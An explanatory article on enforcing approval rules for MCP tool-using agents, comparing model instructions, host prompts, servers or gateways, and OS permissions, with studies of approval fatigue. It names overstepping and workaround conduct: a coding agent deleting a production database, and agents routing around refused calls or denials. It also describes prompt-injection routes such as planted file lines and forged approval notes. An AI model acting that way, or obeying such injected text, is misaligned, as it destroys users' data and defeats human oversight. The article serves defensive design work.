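# Enforcing approval and sandbox rules in tool servers instead of relying on AI agents to follow them

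## How agents call tools, and where a rule can be applied

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools that let it act outside the conversation, for example by editing a file, querying a database, or sending an email. The model itself only produces text. To use a tool, it writes a structured request, called a tool call, which ordinary software reads and carries out.

People who deploy agents want to limit what the agents can do with tools, with rules such as "ask a person before deleting anything". A developer can write an instruction-based rule, which is text that the model reads and is relied on to follow. Or the developer can program software between the model and the files to refuse deletions until a person agrees. This is an enforced rule, and it holds whatever the model outputs. The software could be the application the user is talking to, the server that supplies the delete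 tool, a gateway in front of that server, or the operating system that controls which account may delete what. Engineers and researchers disagree about where the rule belongs, and much of the disagreement is about what information is available at each point when the call arrives.

### One deletion, step by step

Many agents call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. The MCP project published the current version on July 28, 2026, and reported close to half a billion downloads a month across its main developer kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

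*Architecture* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol specification, divides the work among hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application the user works in, such as Claude Code or Visual Studio Code. It runs the model, keeps the conversation, and creates one client for each server it uses. The client only connects the host to that server. The server is the program that offers tools and carries out the calls, either on the user's machine or remotely over the web.

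Suppose a user asks a coding assistant to clear the old drafts out of a project folder, and the assistant finds three. A local server offers it a tool named `delete_files`.

Before the model can use that tool, the client has to request the server's list of tools with `tools/list`. The server returns each tool's name, plain-language description and argument schema, and sometimes tool annotations, which are labels such as "read-only" that MCP treats as hints. The list may depend on the caller's credentials, so a server can omit `delete_files` for a caller with no right to delete. The host merges the lists from all its servers and puts them into the model's context, the text the model works from. The context then contains the user's request, the host's instructions, and descriptions written by whoever built the servers.

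The model picks `delete_files` and writes a call. Without the routine metadata, the message to the server looks like this:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "delete_files",
    "arguments": { "paths": ["draft-1.txt", "draft-2.txt", "draft-3.txt"] }
  }
}
```

The host intercepts the model's call, finds the tool's client, and sends the call through it. The server deletes the draft files and returns a result. The host adds the result to the conversation, and the model tells the user that the drafts are gone.

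The Model Context Protocol's tutorial, *Architecture overview*, illustrates this last stage with three statements of sample code, which find the client, call the tool, and add the result to the conversation. None of these steps involves asking the user for approval. The code is a teaching example, and a working host can do much more, but a developer has to add the approval step.

A refusal comes back by the same route. The specification recommends that clients pass tool errors to the model so that it can correct itself and retry with different arguments. This is sensible when the error is a badly formatted date, but the model may well also send another call after a refused deletion, so an enforced rule has to hold on every retry.

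### When the call is not what the user wanted

The model may misjudge which files count as old drafts. It may also be affected by prompt injection, where the model wrongly treats text in the material it reads as instructions. For example, while looking for drafts, the assistant might open a file containing a line that tells AI assistants to delete more than the user asked. That line is in the same context as the user's request, and the model may act on it.

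Like files, tool descriptions enter the agent's context, and Christian Schneider, writing on MCP security, warns that attackers can hide instructions in them. Several research teams demonstrated this independently in 2025. Tool results also bring outside text into the context.

This complicates every later check, because a call that results from an injection is still well-formed. It has a tool name and a list of paths, like the one above, and nothing in it shows whether the instruction came from the user or from a stranger's file.

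### Four places for "ask a person first"

The earliest place to apply a rule is the model's instructions. The host's developer or the user adds a sentence telling the model to get the user's confirmation in the chat before it deletes anything. The model has more information than any other place where the rule could be applied, because its context includes the whole conversation. It can match "old drafts" to the three file names and detect when a fourth doesn't fit. But the rule works only if the model follows it, even late in a long task and with possibly hostile text in the context. If the model skips the question, no other component detects the omission.

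The next place to apply a rule is the host, where the call leaves the model. The host has the exact arguments, the conversation and, unlike any later component, a screen in front of the user. It can display the three file names and wait for the user to agree before sending the call. The specification lists consent requirements and user authorization decisions among the host's responsibilities. However, the host's only information about the code behind the tool is the name `delete_files`, a description and perhaps an annotation, all supplied by the server. If those are wrong, the question shown to the user is wrong as well. Approval also depends on the user reading the question. A host's rule covers only its own calls, so a company whose staff use several different assistants has to set up the rule in each one.

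The third place is the tool server that receives the call, or a gateway in front of it. The server's code performs the deletion, so its author knows what the tool does, and a check there applies to every host that connects. But MCP is designed to keep the conversation from servers, giving each one only the context it needs and no view into other servers. So the server receives the three file paths but not the reason for deleting them. It also can't reliably identify the calling application. The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) warns that the client's stated name is self-reported and should not be used for security decisions. The *Overview* also makes the protocol stateless, so each request stands alone. If the model sends three calls for one file each, they arrive as three unrelated requests, and the user may be asked three times when once would have been enough.

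A server has no screen, so it normally uses MCP's elicitation feature to send questions to a person through the host. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project's post on the release candidate gives the example of a server that answers a call with "Delete 3 files?" and waits for a yes or no. The server depends on the host to actually put the question to someone.

A gateway, which is a program between hosts and servers, can make the same check just before the call reaches the server. An organization can use one to apply the same rule to many servers. The 2026 version of MCP makes this easier because web requests now carry the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can refuse or hold `delete_files` without opening the message. Servers reject requests whose header and body disagree. The header alone gives an approver little information, though. The specification lets servers copy single values,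 such as a region name, into further headers, but not lists, so a gateway has to read the message itself to show an approver the three paths. Like the server, the gateway doesn't receive the conversation, and it can check only the calls that pass through it.

The fourth place to apply a rule is the authority the agent runs with, which includes its credentials and the environment around it. When the server tries to delete `draft-1.txt`, the operating system checks whether the server's account may do so. If the account can only read, the deletion fails, regardless of why the model requested it. Under MCP, local servers should take their credentials from their environment, which usually means they run under the user's own account, with all the user's rights. Beretta, Carlock and Pease, of the software company Elastic, see higher system risks in local servers because they run commands directly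 on the user's machine, while their main concern with remote servers is access to data.

An operating system has even less context than a tool server. It has an account, a file and an operation, but usually no sign that an AI is involved. It relies on permissions that someone set beforehand. Under an "ask a person first" rule, the person therefore decides when granting the right to delete, which may be long before anyone mentions drafts. Security engineers can narrow such a grant to, for example, three particular files by using a capability, an unforgeable token that names a resource and carries specific rights over it.

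From the first place to the last, there is therefore less information about what the user wanted but more control over the files themselves. Most of the disagreement over where rules belong comes from this tradeoff.

### What the specification asks for

The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the tool-call section of the current specification, describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can find and invoke them on its own based on the context and the user's prompts. It warns that there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny a call, and that applications SHOULD show which tools the model has, indicate when it uses one, and present confirmation prompts. Clients SHOULD also show the user a tool's inputs before sending them, which in the example means the three paths. Developers decide how to do this, since the protocol "does not mandate any specific user interaction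 model". Wang (2026), in *The Human Gate*, an article from the gateway vendor TrueFoundry, reads the specification the same way and says that the approval procedure in the company's own product is a convention on top of MCP, not part of the standard.

MCP uses the capitalized words MUST and SHOULD as defined for internet standards in *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997). MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD marks an item that developers may ignore if they have a valid reason in particular circumstances and have understood and weighed the full implications. A host that deletes the three files without asking anyone can therefore still conform to the specification, if its developers met those conditions.

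*Ambiguity of Uppercase vs Lowercase in RFC 2119 Key Words* (Leiba, 2017) clarified that key words such as "MUST" have their special meanings only in capitals. The front page of the previous version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) *Specification* (2025) adopts this convention. It also contains the sentence "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". Because the "must" is lowercase, the sentence formally states a principle, not a requirement. Further down, the page states that MCP cannot enforce such principles at the protocol level.

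Bradner's guidance partly explains why the maintainers chose SHOULD rather than MUST. It tells writers of standards to use MUST sparingly, where it is needed for programs to work together or to limit behavior that could cause harm, and not to impose a particular method without need. Two programs can exchange messages without an approval dialog. Deleting someone's files is surely potential harm, however, so the guidance allowed a MUST for the human's ability to refuse a tool call, though not for the form of the dialog. The sentence was already in the Model Context Protocol (2024) specification of November 2024, and the draft of the protocol's next revision still has it.

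Most of the firm requirements apply to servers, which MUST validate all tool inputs, implement proper access controls, limit the rate of calls and sanitize their outputs. This list gives only limited support to anyone who wants rules in the server, because "proper" is undefined and none of the four duties involves asking a person for approval. A MUST is also only an instruction to developers. If the developer of the `delete_files` server never wrote an access check, the server can still exchange messages as usual.

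### The reference monitor

The reference monitor is an old standard in computer security for judging where a check should sit. It is a component that checks every access against a policy before the access happens. The classical source is *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force. A reference monitor is always invoked, so no access goes around it. It is also safe from tampering and small enough for people to verify that it works.

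The places where a rule can be applied meet this standard unevenly. The operating system's permission check does well on the first property and reasonably well on the second, but a modern operating system is not small. A check inside the `delete_files` tool can be very small, perhaps a page of code, but it runs only when something calls that tool, and a coding assistant can often use a command line instead. A gateway has the same gap on a larger scale, and Wang grants that it cannot govern MCP traffic that bypasses it. A host can check every call it sends, but hosts are large applications that change often, which makes them hard to verify. Their protection from tampering depends on whether the agent can write to the host's settings.

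A rule in the model's instructions has none of the three properties. Nothing forces the model to consult the rule, injected text competes with it in the same context, and no one can yet verify a large model the way an engineer verifies a page of code. These properties concern what is guaranteed, not how often a model will stop and ask before it deletes three files, which people can measure separately.

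## Relying on the model to follow the rules

Some developers want the model itself to apply the rules, because it has the most information about what the user wants. The companies that train the leading models hold a moderate form of this view. They aim to build models whose judgment people can trust, and they also run checks outside the model.

### The case for judgment

Suppose the user who wants the old drafts deleted had mentioned an hour earlier that an editor was still working from `draft-2.txt`. The operating system would still allow the deletion. An approval box would list three file names, and a user who had forgotten the remark might click yes. A model with the remark in its context can delete the other two files and ask about `draft-2.txt`. A written policy could do the same only if its author had foreseen this situation, which is unlikely.

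The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. In it, OpenAI argues that a model that follows instructions only literally fails to use its abilities where people most need them, in "the cases its users or governors did not fully anticipate" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*).

With fixed rules, someone also has to decide, for each tool, whether "ask a person before deleting anything" applies to it. That is easy for `delete_files` and harder for a tool that archives old records or runs any database query it receives, and the list of tools can change whenever a server's developer releases an update. A model can apply that instruction by its meaning to a tool that nobody has classified. A simple software alternative is to hold every call that nobody has marked as safe. *Ensuring proper AI security controls* (Lambert, 2026) describes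 a personal assistant that waits for the user's confirmation before using any tool without an explicit read-only label. This spares Lambert from writing a policy for each tool, but it relies on accurate labels and delays harmless changes along with harmful ones.

A model's judgment matters most when the permissions it needs for its work also allow a harmful act. An AI office assistant may need permission to read the payroll and to email all staff, which together let it email the payroll to all staff. A security engineer who thinks of that combination could write a rule against it, but a model that recognizes what a payroll is may decline to send it even without a rule.

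### System prompts, rule files and server instructions

Developers and users give a model its rules in text. The host's developer writes a system prompt, which the host places ahead of the conversation. Users and their teams write rule files, plain text files that a coding assistant loads from the project. Claude Code, for example, reads a file called CLAUDE.md, and users can add a rule to it by writing a sentence.

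*Taming the Unpredictable*, a developer's blog post, lists some typical lines from such a file. One tells the model which package installer to use. Another, "Never merge a PR yourself", leaves accepting proposed code changes to a person. The developer eventually replaced these lines with scripts that the host runs automatically, because the instructions depended on the model following them and adding more only added noise.

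MCP also lets a tool server send server instructions, which tell the model how to use that server's tools. GitHub (2025) compares them to a system prompt and uses them to tell the model, for example, which tool to call first. In a Model Context Protocol (2025) blog post, MCP maintainer Ola Hungerford suggests including limits, such as keeping file operations inside the workspace directory. Such an instruction tells the model about the limit, but the server's code still has to enforce it.

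A server's author can't be sure that the model will receive the server's instructions, since each host's developer decides what to do with them. The host may also have an old copy. According to modelcontextprotocol.info's *Server Instructions in Practice*, a host that caches the instructions gets a changed version only when its copy expires or the host starts a refresh.

Even when instructions reach a model, they may have little effect. The blockchain explorer Blockscout first offered its instructions through a tool named `__get_instructions__`, which agents tended to treat as optional. According to Blockscout's *MCP Explained Part 8*, the developers renamed it `__unlock_blockchain_analysis__`, and most models then called it before using any analytical tool. Compliance by most models is not enough, though, for a rule about deleting files.

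Hungerford ran a small test of whether server instructions change what models do. Models reviewed the same proposed code change on GitHub in 40 sessions, half of which included an instruction to follow a three-step procedure. GPT-5-Mini followed the procedure in 8 of 10 sessions with the instruction and in 2 of 10 without it. Claude Sonnet 4 followed it in 9 of 10 with the instruction and in all 10 without it. Ten sessions per condition is very few, both models are more than a year old, and the procedure was meant to keep reviews orderly, not to ensure safety. Still, the result fits the common experience that written instructions help some models a great deal but don't guarantee that any model will comply.

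Hungerford reaches the same conclusion: "Anything you ask a model to do is like rolling dice." For critical actions, especially in security or privacy, Hungerford advises developers to use deterministic rules or hooks (code that runs the same way every time) instead of relying on instructions. The warning carries some weight because Hungerford is a maintainer of the protocol and otherwise recommends the feature in the post.

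### What developers train models to do

A written rule is only as effective as the model's tendency to follow it, which developers try to build in training. Three developers published documents in 2026 describing their aims for this training.

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January and uses it in training. It mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, with firm rules kept for some especially high-stakes cases. When aims conflict, Anthropic wants Claude to prioritize not undermining appropriate human oversight over ethics and helpfulness. Claude may still disagree openly and decline to take part, as a conscientious objector, but it may not lie, sabotage the work or try to escape in order to defeat oversight or resist someone with the authority to stop an action. Claude could therefore refuse to delete the drafts, but if the user halted a deletion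 partway, Claude would have to let the deletion stop. Anthropic also wants Claude to treat instructions inside documents and tool results as information, not as orders.

OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. A new section asks models to support correction and shutdown and to flag any sign that oversight has been compromised. Mowshowitz points out that the spec now also says a model should not get around a restriction through delegation or indirect action, so an agent that may not delete a file may not have another agent delete it. OpenAI also wants models to treat the side effects of their actions as real even when a task looks like a test, unless explicitly instructed otherwise.

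OpenAI has loosened the Model Spec's principle that a model should control and communicate its side effects. The Spec ranks instructions by authority, in what OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the chain of command. The principle used to be at the top level, where only OpenAI can set principles, but it is now at the user level, where a user can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he also relays an assessment by Anthropic's Claude Opus that it makes no functional difference. Letting users waive the principle seems reasonable when they are working on their own files. It is less reassuring for an employer who wants the same care from every employee's assistant. The employer would have to add its own instruction or an outside check.

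Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models on September 14, 2026. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the draft bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. The rule most relevant to tools is that a model must fail a task rather than work around a rule, as reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026). Developers train agents heavily to complete tasks, so without such a rule a model may well treat a refused call as an obstacle to work around. However, Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. The company intends it to guide model development in 2027 and beyond, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026), so there is no evidence yet of how well models would follow the rule after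 training.

All three documents describe what developers want, and models can fall short of it. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models in production "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Outsiders have trouble judging how far models fall short. *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, from the research organization GovAI, reports significant gaps in the public evidence on whether models follow such documents.

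### One sequence of tokens

Better training might close much of that shortfall. The main objection to relying on the model would remain, because it concerns the information the model has to work with. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, develops it for agents that can delete files. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. The host passes the model its rules, its stored memory and its tool results as a single sequence of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes.
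2. Whoever wrote a piece of outside material chose its words, including any claim that a person in charge has approved an action.
3. A false claim of approval can therefore read exactly like a true one.
4. So the model can't verify the claim from the text that contains it, and a rule that depends on who gave permission needs a check outside the text.

Hosts mark where each part of the sequence begins, and these marks affect models' internal activity. Leong trained simple classifiers on that activity in four open-weight models. The classifiers identified the source format of a passage, such as system prompt or memory, with at least 97.5% accuracy. When Leong removed the marks, accuracy fell to chance, so the classifiers had detected formatting rather than a judgment about whom to trust. If a file contains a note saying that the workspace manager has approved a deletion, the formatting can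 show that the note came from a file, but not whether the manager approved the deletion.

Leong grants that an outsider doesn't control the system prompt, the labels the host assigns or any verification that happens outside the model, and does not claim that every sign of a text's origin can be faked. A model could therefore follow a blanket policy of never accepting permission from a file or a tool result, which is close to what Anthropic wants from Claude. Leong's experiments give some support to this approach. The wrongful deletions occurred under system prompts that did not rule out deletion, and largely disappeared under prompts that granted read-only access and explicitly prohibited deletion.

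A blanket policy works better for a flat ban than for a rule to ask a person first, because the second rule sometimes allows a deletion, and the permission reaches the model as more text. The model also cannot simply ignore instructions from outside the conversation, since rule files and server instructions come from there too. It relies on the host to identify which texts to trust, so even this approach depends partly on software outside the model for security.

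Lambert objects that even without an attacker, the model that acts is also the one that has to enforce the rules. In a long conversation, the host may shorten or summarize earlier text to save space, and a rule from the start can get lost. The model may also take something the user says later as contradicting the rule. Lambert wrote after several public failures, including one in April 2026 in which a coding agent deleted the production database of the company PocketOS. He concludes that prompts are fine for style, but critical operations need controls in code.

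### Combining judgment with outside checks

Defenders of trained judgment can accept these arguments against relying on the model alone, because the model can still use its judgment within enforced limits. Leong's work also shows why those limits might not be enough. He built a reference monitor that verified signed records before they reached the model and confined each deletion to the files covered by a token. In 1,350 sandbox trials, the monitor rejected all 750 records that were forged, altered, replayed or unsigned, and no file outside a token's scope was lost. Because these checks are fixed code, the trials confirm that they worked as designed but reveal little about how well they would withstand a determined attacker.

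In another set of trials, a component with a valid token requested deletions within its scope, and the files were deleted in 31 of 42 trials. The monitor allowed the deletions because it checked whether the token covered the files, not whether anyone wanted them deleted. Only the model's judgment could have prevented these deletions, and it mostly didn't. That weakens the defenders' case, but a model that stopped even a quarter of such requests would still prevent some deletions that the monitor would allow.

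Asking the model to follow the rules as well adds little security risk, because a model working inside enforced limits can decline a call that they allow but can't complete one that they forbid. The danger is that people will trust the model and loosen the limits. The two protections also need to fail for different reasons. If an approval box shows only the model's summary of a call, it repeats the model's mistakes. Showing the actual file paths gives the user something independent to check.

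Training can also make an outside check more effective. After a check blocks a deletion, a model that behaves as OpenAI and Microsoft intend would report that it couldn't finish the task. A model that keeps looking for another route could eventually find any gap in the checks, including those that the people who wrote them don't know about.

Anthropic's reason for putting oversight first also suggests combining training with limits outside the model. The company says it is concerned that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. If training can go wrong in that way, it can also fail to teach a model to respect oversight, and a limit outside the model would still hold.

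## Asking a person in the host application

The host is the nearest place outside the model to put a limit, and it can hold a tool call until the user allows it. A rule that the host must ask the user is therefore enforced, even though the answer depends on the user's judgment.

The host also has the full list of tools in the session, including built-in ones that may never pass through an MCP server or gateway, such as a coding assistant's command line. Users who install a stranger's server also don't have to rely on it having its own approval check.

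The MCP Apps extension lets a server supply an interactive page for the host to display, but the host still handles consent. According to the Model Context Protocol project's post on the July 2026 release, any action started from such a page goes through the same audit and consent path as a direct tool call. If a file server's page had a "Delete" button, the host could still stop the deletion and ask the user.

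The weak points are the labels that tell the host when to ask and the attention of the person who answers.

### From tool annotations to prompts

A host that asked users to approve every call would soon wear them out, so it needs a way to distinguish harmless calls, such as listing a folder, from destructive ones, such as emptying it. Since March 2025, MCP has let a server's developer attach four true-or-false hints to each tool. Any hint the developer leaves out takes a default value.

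| Annotation | Default | Meaning when true | What a host can do when it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | false | The tool doesn't modify its environment | Skip the confirmation |
| `destructiveHint` | true | The tool's changes may destroy something, not only add to it | Show a warning before running the tool |
| `idempotentHint` | false | Repeating the call with the same arguments is safe | Retry after a failure |
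| `openWorldHint` | true | The tool interacts with outside entities | Check the result for untrusted content |

The defaults are deliberately conservative. If `delete_files` has no annotations, the host should assume that the tool changes things, may destroy them, is unsafe to repeat and interacts with external systems.

Suppose the user trusts the file server and its developer has labeled every tool. A `list_files` tool marked read-only runs immediately. A `create_folder` tool changes the project but destroys nothing, so the host might show a plain confirmation or none. Before running `delete_files`, the host shows a warning with the three file names and waits for the user's response. The developer could accurately mark that tool idempotent, since deleting the same three files twice leaves the folder in the same state.

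The open-world hint also matters after the call, when the tool returns whatever text it found. Depending on the setting, "outside" in the hint could mean anything beyond the user's machine or anything beyond the company's network. A tool that reads a local folder could correctly be marked false, and the folder could still contain the file with the planted instruction from the earlier example.

In a March 2026 post, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) maintainers reported that many servers shipped without annotations and that hosts varied in how strictly they applied the defaults. No host showed the annotations to users in its approval prompts. The maintainers partly attributed this to a split among MCP's users. Developers of autonomous agents regard confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes, closed environments that limit what an agent can reach, while companies want many more annotations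 than exist.

### Hint or contract

The server's developer writes the annotations and can mislabel a tool by mistake or on purpose. MCP's designers argued about this before they adopted the feature. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's two creators, thought the information would be very useful if it could be trusted, but wondered how a client would use a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the display title.

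They compromised by making every annotation a hint. Clients must treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and each client's developer decides how much weight to give them. This leaves open how a host should know which servers to trust. The maintainers say that in practice most hosts trust all installed servers equally. A server that someone just found online is then trusted as much as one that the user's employer built and runs. The rule about untrusted servers is sound, but it almost never applies in hosts that work this way.

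By March 2026 the community had filed five proposals for new annotations or related features, including one on trust and sensitivity co-written by GitHub and OpenAI. The maintainers responded with tentative questions to ask of any proposal. The most useful is whether it describes a hint or a contract. A hint informs a decision and is still useful if some servers get it wrong. If an annotation has to be true to be useful, it is a contract and belongs in the authorization layer, the transport or the runtime.

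This test is awkward for `readOnlyHint`, because a host that skips a confirmation prompt for a tool labeled read-only depends on the label being true. The maintainers name confirmation prompts as the most common use of annotations. They accept that the hint isn't actionable when it comes from an untrusted server, and they advise host developers to keep actual safety guarantees in deterministic controls. Using a hint to add a prompt is safer, since a false "destructive" label leads only to an unnecessary click.

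A host could also work out for itself what a tool does. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested a language model that sorted tools by consequence from their names, descriptions and argument schemas. On 100 tools that Yan had not used to refine the instructions, the model's main label agreed with human annotators 90% of the time. When Yan simulated a ban on each category of action on all 120 tools, 14% of the tools that should have been blocked got through. The server's developer writes the descriptions as well as the server's own labels, so this method helps much more when those labels are missing than when they are dishonest.

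A Tool Annotations Interest Group is continuing work on the vocabulary. Its charter, published by the Model Context Protocol project, refers to six proposals. The group can only recommend changes. One of its open questions is how annotations should interact with human approval.

### The lethal trifecta

Labels describe one tool at a time, so even honest ones can miss dangerous combinations of tools. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), the developer Simon Willison names three things that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. He argues that if an agent has all three, someone who controls one piece of the untrusted content may be able to use prompt injection to make the agent send out the private data.

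Whether a tool that searches email is harmless or contributes to a leak depends on what else the agent can use in that session. The tool would be accurately labeled read-only, so a host that skips prompts for read-only tools would never ask the user about it. The MCP maintainers cite a demonstration in which researchers combined a malicious calendar event, a calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's machine. The maintainers note that users routinely mix tools from several servers, and conclude that the risk is a property of the session.

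The best argument for asking in the host is probably that the host has a list of all the connected tools. The email server's developer can't know that the user has also connected a web browser and a messaging tool. A host could mark the session as tainted once the agent has read outside content, and from then on require approval for any call that could send data out. Several of the proposed annotations would supply the labels for such a rule. The model would be as easy to fool as before, but the host would hold the harmful call until the user approved it.

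A user who sees a single approval prompt can miss the same kind of risk. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. Planted text in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a report, and some steps later the agent asks to send the report to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a user who sees only that last request has no reason to refuse it. The host has a record of the earlier steps, but the record helps only if the host shows it to the user in a form they can understand.

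### How people answer the prompts

Under the March 2025 version of the MCP specification, which Glama (2025) reproduces, users should understand what each tool does before they authorize it. The evidence from 2026 suggests that many users approve without looking closely.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reported that users of Claude Code, the company's coding assistant, accept 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the share at 97% in August. These rates don't necessarily show that users approve prompts carelessly, since most requests are for routine commands and an attentive user would approve most of them too. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they do push back on some things. But a person may reject a plan out of taste, so the plan rejection rate and the prompt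 approval rates don't measure the same kind of vigilance.

The host enforces its prompts against the model, but users who are tired of them can also switch them off, and many do. Anthropic found that 62% of users had used the mode that bypasses permissions or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study to find out whether people notice a bad request. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

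Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the test conditions put the human reviewers at a disadvantage. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had little to lose by clicking yes. A developer whose own database is at risk may well review requests more carefully. Low stakes do less to explain the decline over a session, because the stakes were low throughout.

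Surveys of working developers support the same conclusion, though their numbers are less reliable. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed people who use coding agents, recruiting them in August and September 2026 through LinkedIn, referrals and the research platform Prolific. They kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, failed attention checks, suspiciously fast answers and likely bots. Of these respondents, 63% said they required approval or warnings before risky actions, the most common safeguard, but 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review.

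Respondents who reviewed code carefully weren't reliably more careful about approving actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference too small to mean anything in a sample of this size. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often did so, compared with 43% of the rest. That gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. They suggest that some developers may shift their attention from approval prompts to watching the agent work, since 57% said they watched its output and stepped in when needed.

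The headline figure sets a low bar by counting "at least one of seven types". For single types, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets to 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools. Approving a familiar command at a glance can be reasonable, and Wu and colleagues treat it as a habit rather than a mistake. They didn't ask which actions respondents had approved in advance through their settings. The answers are self-reports from volunteers, nearly two-thirds of them in the United States, and a one-time survey can't show cause and effect.

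For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that careful checking defeats the point of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". However, 77% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely, so people do pay some attention to the stakes. These are volunteers' descriptions of their own behavior, so they probably overstate how careful people are.

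Users who refuse a request may not know what their refusal covers. One of Salerno's interviewees turned down several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach stayed within the limits. Salerno and colleagues recommend that hosts let users specify whether they are denying one action or ruling out a whole approach.

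### Better prompts and fewer prompts

Supporters of approval in the host application could argue that the prompts in these studies were bad, and that designers know how to make better ones. Hossain and colleagues tested this argument with 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions about an agent's requests. Half the requests broke a restriction the user had set.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
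|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice example, the last design would show the user that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and link that statement to the recorded steps behind it. Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the facts. The further gain from organizing them was 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the two fuller designs.

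Better prompts help, but people using the best one still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, in a study where half of all requests were unsafe. Hossain and colleagues warn that habit becomes the main danger when violations are rare, as they usually are at work. Answering prompts also takes time. Anthropic estimates that developers face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day from Claude Code's prompts. At 33 seconds each, a hundred decisions would take 55 minutes, and few people will spend that long. A fuller prompt is realistic only if the host shows prompts much less often.

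Yan tested whether letting users set rules in advance could reduce approval prompts without weakening protection. In the study, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants decided on each action individually. Others first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. The standing rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but participants who used them blocked about 40% of the overreach, compared with about 60% for those who decided on each action.

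The reason is the rules people chose. They set 114 of 140 rules to "ask", which left the decision to a prompt, and then approved two-thirds of the overreach that the prompts showed them. People didn't pay closer attention to each prompt when they saw fewer of them. The 16 "never" rules stopped 31 actions without anyone having to review them. Yan counted anything outside the assigned task as overreach, including a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which most people in every group were happy to allow, so participants would stand by some of their approvals. Yan also added people to the standing-rules group after the initial random assignment, so the comparison is not fully randomized.

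A host's developer can instead decide which actions require a person's approval. Ou (2026), in *Confirmation Fatigue and the Protocol Gap in Agentic AI Oversight*, describes a common scheme with three levels of risk. The host lets the agent read freely, logs reversible changes, and requires approval for irreversible actions such as payments or permanent deletion. Wu and colleagues recommend a similar scheme that also bans some actions outright. However, whether an action is reversible depends on where it happens. `destructiveHint` has the same value whether the agent deletes a draft from a folder under version control or the only copy from cloud storage, although only the second is serious. The host may have to check whether a backup exists before it decides whether to ask. People in Salerno's survey cared about whether actions could be reversed, and the researchers suggest that prompts should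 show whether and how an action can be rolled back.

Anthropic has gone further and replaced most approval prompts with checks by a model. In Claude Code's auto mode, which became the default on several plans in August 2026, a classifier reviews the riskier calls and blocks those that look destructive or go beyond what the user authorized. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to approve a call it should block. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

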